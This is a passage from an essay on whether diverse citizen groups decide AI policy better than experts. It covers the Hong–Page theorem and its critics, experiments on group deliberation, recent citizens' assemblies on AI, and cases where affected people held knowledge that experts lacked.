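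Daniel Kuehn and Daniel Singer have defended Hong and Page on this point, and Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, thinks their defences answer the objection. Singer replies that Hong and Page measured diversity badly. Their measure compares two solvers' jumps position by position, so a solver with jumps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with jumps of 9, 5 and 6, although both get stuck in exactly the same places. Singer proposes measuring coverage instead, the share of all possible jumps that a team's members have between them.

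With jumps of up to 20, ten solvers can get a perfect score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity while having only 10 different jumps between them. A random team of ten has about 16 on average. A team with a perfect score may therefore have fewer ways to escape from a local optimum than a random team does, which could explain Thompson's result.

In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulation with jumps of up to 12 and found that the random teams were indeed strong because of their coverage. In nearly half the trials, the random team had all twelve jumps. Such a team searches exhaustively within its range, and no skill in choosing three good jumps can beat that.

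The defence therefore preserves the claim about diversity, but the claim then gives less support to including everyone. Ten solvers are often enough to cover twelve jumps. If the useful ways of thinking about an AI policy were as few and as common as those jumps, a small random group would have most of them, and adding the rest of the population would change very little.

### When expertise wins

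The random values on the circle also make expertise almost useless. Each position's value is independent of the others, so there is no particular reason for a jump that worked well in one place to work well in another. Patrick Grim and colleagues objected that Hong and Page's "experts" do not succeed repeatedly, as real experts do, and Reijula and Kuorikoski agree. Problems about AI usually have some structure that experienced people can use. For example, someone who has handled many security flaws will know that attackers start work as soon as they learn of a flaw, so it is better to have the repair ready before announcing the flaw. This applies equally whether a person or an AI model finds the flaw.

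Reijula and Kuorikoski add structure to the model with a "stairway", a series of rising values that a solver can climb with the right jumps. If a stairway requires jumps of 5 and 12, for example, a team with both can keep climbing while other teams get stuck. Teams of the best solvers did better than random teams when teams were small and the stairway required few different jumps. Random teams did slightly better when teams were large and the stairway required many.

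Grim and colleagues similarly found that diversity beat expertise when a diverse group had a wide enough range of ideas to draw on. In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) derives a comparable threshold for voting, at which relying less on a shared opinion leader makes up for lower competence.

If these results carry over to AI, the best team depends on the question. A few specialists are the right team to judge whether a thief could copy a model's weights from a particular data centre. A national plan for dealing with AI-assisted attacks requires knowledge of hospitals, banks, insurance, policing and software repair, among other things, and a team of the best security researchers may get stuck on the parts outside security.

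Romaniega also proves a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. In the able team, no member ever makes a solution worse, and in some situations every member knows the best solution. The diverse team has a wider range of ideas, but one of its members makes one solution worse. If one member of a team changes a solution and the next changes it back, they disagree and the search stops there. Under these rules, the able team always reaches the best solution, while the diverse team sometimes ends in a disagreement.

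This result depends on its assumptions as heavily as the original does. Romaniega assumes that wherever the able team doesn't already know the answer, one of its members can find an improvement, so the team has all the diversity the problem requires. Romaniega claims only that a small change to Hong and Page's assumptions can reverse their conclusion, not that the theorem describes real politics. The harmful member could be an uninformed citizen, but an engineer who confidently recommends a faulty safeguard could do the same damage, and the rest of the group might find the engineer harder to overrule.

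### Yes-or-no questions

Many public decisions about AI come down to two options, such as whether to release a model or withhold it. Weymark proves in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the theorem cannot apply to them. Suppose one option is good and the other bad. The diversity assumption requires that some solver can improve on the bad option by moving to the good one. Since solvers never make things worse, that solver stays at the good option if it starts there. It therefore finds the best solution from every starting point, which contradicts the assumption that no solver can.

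Adding a few more options may not be enough to make the model useful. When Duijf ran a version of the simulation with ten options, the diverse and expert teams did equally well.

Duijf then built a different model for yes-or-no questions. Each person relies on five of the 13 or 17 available sources of evidence and gives the answer that most of the five support. Some sources are more reliable than others. An expert team is the nine people with the highest individual accuracy, and a diverse team is nine people whose sources overlap as little as possible.

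Expert teams did better than diverse teams when the average source pointed to the right answer only 55 or 60 per cent of the time, and diverse teams did better at 70 or 75 per cent. At 65 per cent the outcome varied. The pattern was nearly the same whether people shared only their conclusions or all their evidence.

The experts mostly relied on the same few excellent sources. When they shared only their conclusions, their team was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. The expert team still beat the diverse team when the other sources were poor, because the diverse team relied on those too. When all the sources were fairly good, the diverse team gained more from using many sources than it lost from using some weaker ones.

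Diversity therefore helps most among people who are already well informed, which is a problem for Landemore's argument. Duijf estimates from research on voters that the average citizen's accuracy on political questions is below 80 per cent and probably below 70. Expert teams outperform diverse teams in that range, so Duijf concludes that small citizens' assemblies should prioritize expertise over diversity when choosing members, if only the quality of their decisions matters.

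That conclusion seems premature for a mini-public on AI, because its members hear evidence before they decide. In terms of the model, the organisers replace some of the members' poor sources with better ones, which could move the group into the range where diverse groups do better. But if all the members hear the same few experts, their sources overlap more and the group loses some of its diversity. Organisers could reduce this problem by inviting experts who disagree.

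Weymark's proof also suggests involving more people early, because officials have usually discarded the other options by the time a government asks whether to release a model. A varied group has more to contribute before then, when somebody might suggest giving hospitals access a month before everyone else, or making the company pay for repairs that small organisations can't afford.

### Recognising a better solution

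A group may have the right idea without realising that the idea is right. In the simulation, however, a solver can see the exact value of any position it looks at, so Ana knows at once that Ben's suggestion is an improvement, as if an oracle had told her. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, calls this an "oracle assumption" and argues that Landemore underestimates the complexity of political problems by relying on it.

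Some AI problems do come close to this. A jailbreak is hard to find, but anyone who has one can demonstrate it in minutes. The report that apparently led to the ban on Fable 5 came from Amazon, although Anthropic had tested the safeguards itself. Listing the harms a model could cause is similar in some ways, since people may readily accept an example they would never have thought of. There is a good case for giving these tasks to as many different people as possible, whatever their average ability.

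Choosing between policies is much harder. Suppose one member of a group proposes licensing private verifiers and another proposes making companies liable for the harm their models do. Nobody can look up which proposal would prevent more attacks, so the group has to predict their effects, and it may exchange a good proposal for a worse one that someone defends more eloquently. A diverse group will have more ideas to choose from, including more bad ones.

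A separate problem is that the model assumes everyone agrees on how good each solution is. This may be roughly true of a group repairing software, but it isn't true of a group deciding how much risk to accept, because its members will disagree about which changes are improvements. The search may then keep returning to the same solutions or stop at whichever one the group was considering when it ran out of time.

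In Hong and Page's model, every search ends with the whole team agreeing. Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely produces unanimity. Romaniega calls this a contradiction, since anyone who rejects a consequence of the theorem has to reject one of its assumptions. Landemore can reply that this is why she adds a majority vote. The vote settles the disagreement, but her argument for voting relies on jury theorems and the diversity prediction theorem, and the Hong–Page theorem does not guarantee that voters meet the conditions of those theorems.

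Two of the theorem's other assumptions are less troublesome. AI policy is clearly difficult enough that no single expert always finds the best answer. For most policies that governments have adopted, someone could plausibly suggest an improvement. But some problems may require an idea that nobody has yet. If no one can yet think of a reliable way to tell whether an advanced AI system is hiding its aims, a larger group will get stuck in the same place as a smaller one.

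### The whole public, a lottery or a more varied panel

The model gives little support to involving the whole public at once. Doubling the random team from ten solvers to twenty raised its score only from 94.53 to 94.72. Doubling the team of best solvers helped much more, raising its score from 92.56 to 93.78, but twenty of the best still did worse than ten random ones. The benefit comes from having different kinds of solvers, and adding more people helps little once a team has most of those kinds. Landemore also limits group size for "deliberative feasibility", since only a small fraction of a country can take part in one discussion.

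Benson builds an alternative model of deliberation that doesn't need an oracle. In this model, each additional person of the same cognitive type contributes less than the one before. Benson therefore favours selection by lottery over both elections and epistocracy, but also concludes that diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation is better than every non-democratic alternative.

Kelly points out that lotteries produce a diverse group only if different ways of thinking are spread fairly evenly through the population. If 99.99 per cent of people think about a problem in the same way, a random sample will almost always contain only those people, even if every other way of thinking can be found among the rest. Kelly expects this to be a problem in large countries, where political parties and the media present each issue to millions of people in the same few ways.

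This is more serious the rarer the useful ways of thinking are. A random group of 100 people has about a 95 per cent chance of including someone with a way of thinking that 3 per cent of the population shares. If only one person in a thousand shares it, the chance is about 10 per cent. A lottery would therefore probably include people who have had a benefit claim refused by a computer, but probably not anyone who has defended a hospital's network against an attack. Balancing the sample by age, sex and region wouldn't help much.

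Organisers could invite such people deliberately. Landemore rejects oversampling unusual ways of thinking as impractical and undesirable. Her objection seems right for a legislature, which has to deal with every kind of problem and whose members claim to represent everyone. It is less convincing for an advisory group on a single AI model, where a hospital's network manager would fairly clearly have something to add.

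Of the three options, a more varied expert panel has the most direct support from Hong and Page's work. In their own illustration, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants, all of them capable and scoring between 60 and 90 per cent, and has to choose between the top 20 and a random 20. Duijf's finding that diversity helps among people who are already well informed also supports such a panel. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) has already raised this objection to *Democratic Reason*, arguing that Hong and Page's results suggest that at least some non-democratic bodies would make better decisions than a democracy. This is plausible, because a government free to select for both competence and diversity should be able to do better than a lottery, which selects for neither.

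That assumes the government will select well. The people who appoint a panel may not know which differences matter, and they may prefer candidates who think as they do. A company choosing its own reviewers also has a reason to avoid anyone likely to raise an inconvenient objection. A lottery can't be biased this way, so it may be the better choice when nobody trusts the selector, even if an ideal selector would do better.

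A panel and a lottery can also be combined. In Romaniega's example, Ana and Ben outperform every other pair because Ana is the best solver and Ben can continue from the one point where she gets stuck. A group of security researchers and citizens might work the same way, with the citizens pointing out harms and options that the researchers had missed. But in the example, Ana always lets Ben take over when she is stuck and always accepts his improvement. A security researcher may not notice that she is stuck, and a citizen who has just listened to her for an hour may not feel able to tell her.

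## Deliberation: what discussion adds, and what public assemblies on AI have shown

A group benefits from what its members know only if they tell each other. Suppose a group is choosing between releasing an AI model now and giving defenders a two-week head start. A citizen who manages a hospital's network says that her hospital takes six weeks to install any repair, because it has to test the repair on its medical equipment first. This weakens the case for two weeks and leads the group to consider a longer head start. If the group had only voted on the two original plans, it would not have learned about the delay or considered a third option.

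But a group can also talk for hours without anyone mentioning the six weeks. Psychologists have produced both outcomes in experiments.

### When discussion helps

One of their favourite tests is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

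Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Of the individuals, 9 per cent solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups. If groups succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the task alone, we would expect about 40 per cent of them to succeed. Some groups therefore probably found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

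The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes such results as evidence that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, so they reason better when they have to convince someone else. Another explanation is that the groups followed their most confident member, who happened to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They showed people arguments against the answers they had given, without indicating how confident the arguer was. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

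Anyone can check the answers to these puzzles after hearing the explanation, which is also true of a jailbreak but not of a forecast. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) tested numerical estimates. A live crowd of 5,180 people was asked questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone and then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 individual answers.

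Those four groups contained only 20 people. Keeping them separate probably helped, because a mistake that one group adopted could not spread to the others. A citizens' assembly of 40 could do the same by splitting into eight tables and averaging their forecasts, instead of asking the whole room to agree on a number. But few people have anything to compare with when they estimate how soon other developers will match a model that one company is withholding, whereas they can estimate a tower's height from buildings they know.

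### When discussion makes things worse

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. The full information clearly favoured one candidate, and when every member had all of it, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the experimenters divided the best candidate's strengths among the members, so that each saw only a few. These groups could still have pooled all the information by talking, but only about 18 per cent of them chose the best candidate.

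Part of the reason is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that everyone in a group of four knows has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30 per cent chance. In a group of twelve, the first figure rises to 99 per cent and the second stays at 30. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members knew everything.

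This is awkward for epistemic democrats, because the hospital's network manager is invited for what only she knows, and groups tend to miss information that only one member has. Asking everyone to write down what they know before the discussion starts might help.

People also conform to one another's views. For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to factual questions about geography and crime, asking each question five times. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's estimate did not improve. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of guesses shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, individual guesses must have become more accurate on average. So the students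 learned from one another, but anyone who took their growing agreement as a sign that the group was right would have been misled. The students saw only numbers and could not ask for reasons, whereas the crowd in Navajas and colleagues' experiment could.

When people who already agree discuss politics, they tend to become more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people from two cities in Colorado, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. The same could happen to a company's safety team or to a group of citizens who are worried about AI.

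Most of a mini-public's rules are meant to prevent these failures. The lottery mixes people who disagree, and moderators stop confident speakers from taking over.

### From 7,000 letters to 20 proposals

A mini-public starts with a remit, the question it has to answer. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Democratic AI is Possible* that an outside organisation with experience of such events often runs the mini-public.

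In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the participants were chosen. The Swiss federal statistics office drew 7,000 addresses at random in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 participants, weighting the lottery so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position.

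The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university degree or equivalent made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group. But no weighting can correct for the fact that everyone in the group was willing to give up two weekends to discuss AI. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put some people off even answering the questionnaire.

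On the first day, participants agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI, and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard more from experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day, they drafted proposals at separate tables, debated them together, voted where they disagreed, and edited the final wording. The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

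The main expert on both days of presentations was a professor from the centre that organised the assembly. One proposal was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented to them. Participants may have wanted the funding anyway. In the questionnaire, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

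### How organisers can steer a panel

The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI over three weekends in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. It asked 60 citizens chosen by lottery how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it mainly lent support to existing EU policies that large technology companies had helped shape.

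Part of the steering came from the question, which asked how AI should develop and so assumed that it would. Citizens who wanted to stop some of that development had little chance to say so. The organisers gave no introductory briefing, but they handed out a list of books and films that included books by Microsoft's president and a co-founder of DeepMind, as well as *Black Mirror* and *Blade Runner 2049*. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights campaign groups.

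The organisers also intervened during the panel. When a participant pointed out that a session on AI in warfare had often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else. After participants criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion.

The most serious of these charges is that the experts were changed because citizens were reaching an unwelcome view. If true, this would undermine the panel as evidence of what citizens think after a fair hearing, whatever they eventually recommended. Petit and Oleart's claim that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the economic proposals is weaker. The Belgian presidency's own report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), also records citizens suggesting a robot tax to pay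 for training and warning that monopolies give a few companies too much power. According to Press Club Brussels, the citizens raised concerns about deepfakes and the environment that EU policy did not cover sufficiently. A panel completely steered by its organisers would hardly have added such concerns to the agenda.

Petit and Oleart saw a different problem at a 2023 European panel on virtual worlds. Experts answered participants' early questions in a short round at the end of the first weekend, alongside joke answers from an improv troupe. In the final working session, a participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

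### What participants learned

The organisers of the main assemblies on AI have published each assembly's size and subject. The table's figures for the British panel come from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. For Meta's 2023 forum, Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* gives the number of participants and Democracy Technologies gives the number of sessions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers the event on Colorado's law. A dash marks a missing figure.

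| Assembly | Participants | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 | 2 online sessions | How chatbots should advise people and interact with them |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, November 2023 | 11 | 4 days | The AI Safety Summit and the public's part in decisions |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | 3 weekends | The development of AI in Europe |
| US deliberation on AI policies, October 2025 | 254 | – | Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about people |
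| Industry-Wide Forum, US and India, November 2025 | 503 | – | How AI agents should behave |
| Meta's forum on AI wearables, US, November 2025 | 319 | – | What AI glasses may record and who decides |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 | 4 days | The risks and governance of AI |

Stanford's events are deliberative polls, a method that James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again. According to a source quoted in Colorado Politics (2026), as well as receiving information, participants hear arguments for and against a proposal and judge their merits. At the wearables forum, an AI-assisted platform ran the small groups, managing the speaking queue and prompting quiet members to talk.

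That forum also tested what people had learned. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gave participants the same multiple-choice questions before and after.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What it means for a language model to hallucinate | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
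| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned the terminology much better than they learned how the technology works. This may not matter much for deciding whether a stranger's glasses should be able to film you, since most people already know what it is like to be filmed. It would matter more for judging whether a model's safeguards will hold. Answering the same questions twice may also have raised the scores. The lab surveyed a control group who did not take part, which could have shown how large this effect was, but it published only how that group compared with participants at the start.

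The Belgian organisers chose to leave out technical explanations because they regarded the citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". That choice makes sense for a three-weekend panel if citizens are there to say what they value. But one panel member said it was logical that the panel had little to say about the economic system, because its members were less informed about it.

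### How opinions changed

The clearest pattern is that people come away from these events more favourable to AI. At Meta's three yearly forums from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by 1 to 12 percentage points. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Participants in the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards.

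People may fear AI less once they understand it better. The briefings and experts may also have been too favourable, since AI companies, an AI research centre and a government that wanted to encourage AI paid for these events. A deliberative poll by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues on the use of AI in parole, welfare and the placement of refugees compared participants with a control group, and again found that support for AI rose. This shows that the event changed people's minds, rather than the news or the repeated survey, but not whether the information that changed them was good or one-sided. Researchers could test that by running two panels on the same question with different experts.

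Participants came to think better of AI in general but also wanted tighter limits on AI glasses, a kind of product Meta sells. Opposition to glasses that start recording on their own rose from 55 to 73 per cent, and support for having no rules about using AI glasses in public fell from 36 to 24 per cent. These results are evidence against the suspicion that such forums simply persuade people to like a sponsor's products.

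Some apparent changes of opinion came mostly from people who previously had none. The share who thought governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 32 to 39 per cent, but the share with no opinion fell by just as much, and the average rating hardly moved. In its report on the 2023 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) adds that unchanged opinions are considered judgments too. The amount of change is therefore a poor measure of how well people deliberated.

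Davies (2024), who helped run the British panel, found in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that many of the Belgian panel's nine messages were similar to the British panel's findings. The two panels were chosen by separate lotteries, so their agreement suggests that the results did not depend on who happened to take part. It is weaker evidence that the citizens were right, because both groups had lived through the same year of news about ChatGPT.

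### What companies and governments did with the results

Ovadya and colleagues rank democratic processes by how much power they have. One level above unilateral decisions, a process informs whoever is in charge, who may use or ignore the result. At the next level, the process produces a complete decision that takes effect unless those in charge veto it by a procedure fixed in advance. Above that, its decisions are binding. At still higher levels, certain events, such as a company's plan to deploy a new model, automatically trigger a binding process, and eventually democratic bodies decide when such processes take place.

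The assemblies in the table were only advisory. After the Industry-Wide Forum, participants supported using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but less cautious if the user had to approve the final step. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and three other companies took part. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer says the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Neither this announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) names a product that any of the companies changed. Companies are likely to welcome advice that agrees with their plans, so we can only tell whether they listen when an assembly recommends something they would rather not do.

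Anthropic went slightly further with its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the clauses to train a model that it released, which is a small but traceable effect. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google and OpenAI among the other companies that have commissioned deliberation. Claudia Chwalisz of DemNext objects that companies keep control of the agenda in such projects, and that some have filtered out people who know nothing about AI.

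Governments have not clearly done more. A Belgian official promised to pass the panel's work on to politicians as possible inspiration for the EU's 2024 to 2029 priorities, but negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act two months before the panel first met. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, reports that the British panel made seven recommendations, starting with a global governing body for AI. That panel was an unofficial event held alongside the government's summit. Two weeks later, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), Connected by Data noted one mention of the panel by an environmental charity and asked readers whether they knew of others.

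More official assemblies may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first report on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and did so again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent assembly in Britain. At the global level, the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of online questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five designs for bringing citizens into global decisions, including a panel that would review the results of AI summits.

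### The missing comparison with experts

The organisers measured what participants learned, how their opinions changed and whether they thought the event worthwhile (87 per cent did at the wearables forum). But the epistemic claim requires evidence that decisions are better when citizens take part than when experts decide alone. None of these assemblies compared its conclusions with those of an expert group considering the same question, or checked which were right.

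Participants' satisfaction is no substitute for that comparison. After the Belgian panel, its members were more confident that citizens chosen by lottery could develop a vision on complex issues, with an average score of 4.4 out of 5, up from 3.8. They may have been right, but the students in Zurich also became more confident after seeing each other's estimates, and as a group they were no more accurate.

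Most of the questions would also have made a comparison difficult. Whether people should control when their own glasses record, for example, is largely a question about what they want, so an engineer's answer is no better than anyone else's. These forums are good evidence that a varied group of citizens can discuss AI seriously and reach reasoned views on such matters, but they provide almost no evidence on whether citizens can judge technical risks.

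Organisers could run a direct test fairly cheaply by asking a mini-public, a panel of experts and a mixed group to forecast events that will be settled within a year, such as whether anyone will get round a particular model's safeguards in its first three months. Each group would answer before and after deliberating, and the organisers would score all the forecasts. In the LEAP surveys, the public's forecasts were no better than those of experts. But respondents did not discuss the questions as a mini-public would, so the results do not show whether deliberation would have narrowed the gap.

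### A small panel in place of the public

Petit and Oleart quote Lafont's view that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She regards giving a mini-public the power to decide as another shortcut, even if it judged well, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few dozen or few hundred people who took part.

Choosing participants by lottery doesn't answer this, because deliberation changes their views. Before the wearables forum, 48 per cent of participants opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public, and afterwards 65 per cent did. If the sample was representative, the rest of the public still thinks roughly what the participants thought at the start. A government that followed the forum would be acting on a majority that existed only among the participants.

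The objection is also epistemic. A mini-public disbands after its last session, so it won't notice if its recommendation fails. Journalists, trade unions, opposition parties and campaign groups remain, and they can force a government to reconsider. Petit and Oleart complain that European panels push such organisations aside in favour of the "everyday citizen". If so, a government could end up hearing from 60 people who have studied AI for three weekends instead of critics who have followed it for years.

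One reply is that a mini-public can inform the wider debate. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, journalists and advocates can spread the reasons behind a panel's conclusions, and these should carry some weight with a public that the panel resembles. But that depends on someone reporting them, and the Belgian citizens wrote that they were surprised by how little interest their country's media had shown.

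Another reply is to let far more people take part. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI tools can organise discussions among tens of thousands of people by summarising what they say. But Weinberg warns that if 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold their point into a general category or drop it. Discussion groups already tend to overlook what only a few members know, and a careless summary would make that worse.

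The objection is strongest against a panel whose decisions are final, and much weaker against one that advises a parliament in public, particularly where the alternative is a framework that officials write and keep secret. Ireland went further by giving voters the final decision. After a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's restrictions on abortion, the government put a change to a referendum in 2018. Opponents could attack the assembly's conclusions during the campaign, and voters approved the change by about two to one.

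## What affected people know about AI harms that experts miss

A hospital's network manager knows how long a software repair takes because she installs it. Her knowledge is situated, meaning it comes from her position or experience. People also gain situated knowledge when a decision affects them. A computer system may wrongly calculate that a man owes the government money. He may know at once that the figure is wrong because he remembers which weeks he worked that year, but the engineers who built the system have no record of those weeks.

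Consulting more experts doesn't help if none of them is in a position to see a particular harm, and the usual ways of consulting them make such gaps hard to notice. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks. The ratings can show which of these risks worry the specialists most, but not whether the list is missing one. The researchers acknowledge that their categories may have hidden important distinctions.

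The idea that affected people know things experts miss comes from Dewey, who compared the public to someone wearing a shoe that pinches. In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that Dewey explains the strengths of democracy better than Condorcet's theorem or the Hong–Page theorem does. Those theorems describe how a group reaches a single decision. Dewey saw democracy as a series of experiments in which a community tries a policy, finds out how it affects people, and changes it. This works only if the people who live with the policy report its effects, for example by voting or protesting.

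Anderson uses the example of groups that manage village forests in South Asia. Women in these villages usually gather the firewood, so they know how much a household needs and where to find it. Anderson argues that groups that excluded women made worse decisions because they lacked this knowledge.

Bohman (2006) argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Epistemic Benefits of Diversity* that extra contributions to deliberation are valuable only if they add perspectives. By that measure, a forestry group of twenty men would gain more from adding one woman than from adding another twenty men.

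### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. But according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, on 13 May the agriculture ministry found lamb from these hills with radioactive caesium 50 per cent above the limit. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and other upland areas. It said the ban would last three weeks, then extended it indefinitely. The restrictions initially affected more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the UK total.

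The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and traced the scientists' mistake in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). The scientists expected contamination to fall quickly because they relied on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. Caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, so plants kept absorbing it through their roots and sheep kept eating the plants. The scientists took about two years to work this out, and the last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012.

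The farmers knew how sheep and hill farms would respond to the scientists' remedies. When officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, they knew there was far too little of it. One farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". To test whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the ground would lock up the caesium, the scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason they had given.

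The farmers did not know how caesium behaves in peat, so they could not have corrected the more damaging mistake. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known and had warned the government. A better choice of scientists might therefore have corrected the forecast without the farmers' help, although it would not have saved the bentonite trial.

Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same area. Scientists answered that the ratio of two caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. The farmers had doubted the scientists' certainty mainly because they remembered how officials had covered up the fire. They were right to doubt it, though those who thought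 none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were also wrong.

The authorities seem to have learned little from this. During Cumbria's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, officials searched by helicopter for half a million sheep they believed were missing. In an interview for *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, a local person explained that the officials were using figures from a June two years earlier, when there would have been many more sheep on the farms than in May. The officials "just wouldn't have it". When the army arrived, it did look for people with local knowledge.

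### AIDS activists and clean data

American AIDS activists had much more success. In the 1980s there was no effective treatment for AIDS, and many patients could get promising drugs only by joining a clinical trial. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they preferred similar patients who had taken no other drugs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes Terry Sutton, a patient who hoped that an experimental drug would stop an infection from blinding him. The trial excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection. Sutton's roommate was putting off all treatment so that he would still qualify for the best trial when it opened.

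The activists knew how patients behaved under such rules. Some lied to get into trials, and others secretly took additional medicines during them. Some trials couldn't recruit enough people because the treatments on offer were so unattractive. A researcher who looked only at the protocol would wrongly think the data were clean. The activists argued that trials with looser rules and more varied patients would be fairer and give researchers more information about how the drugs worked in ordinary practice.

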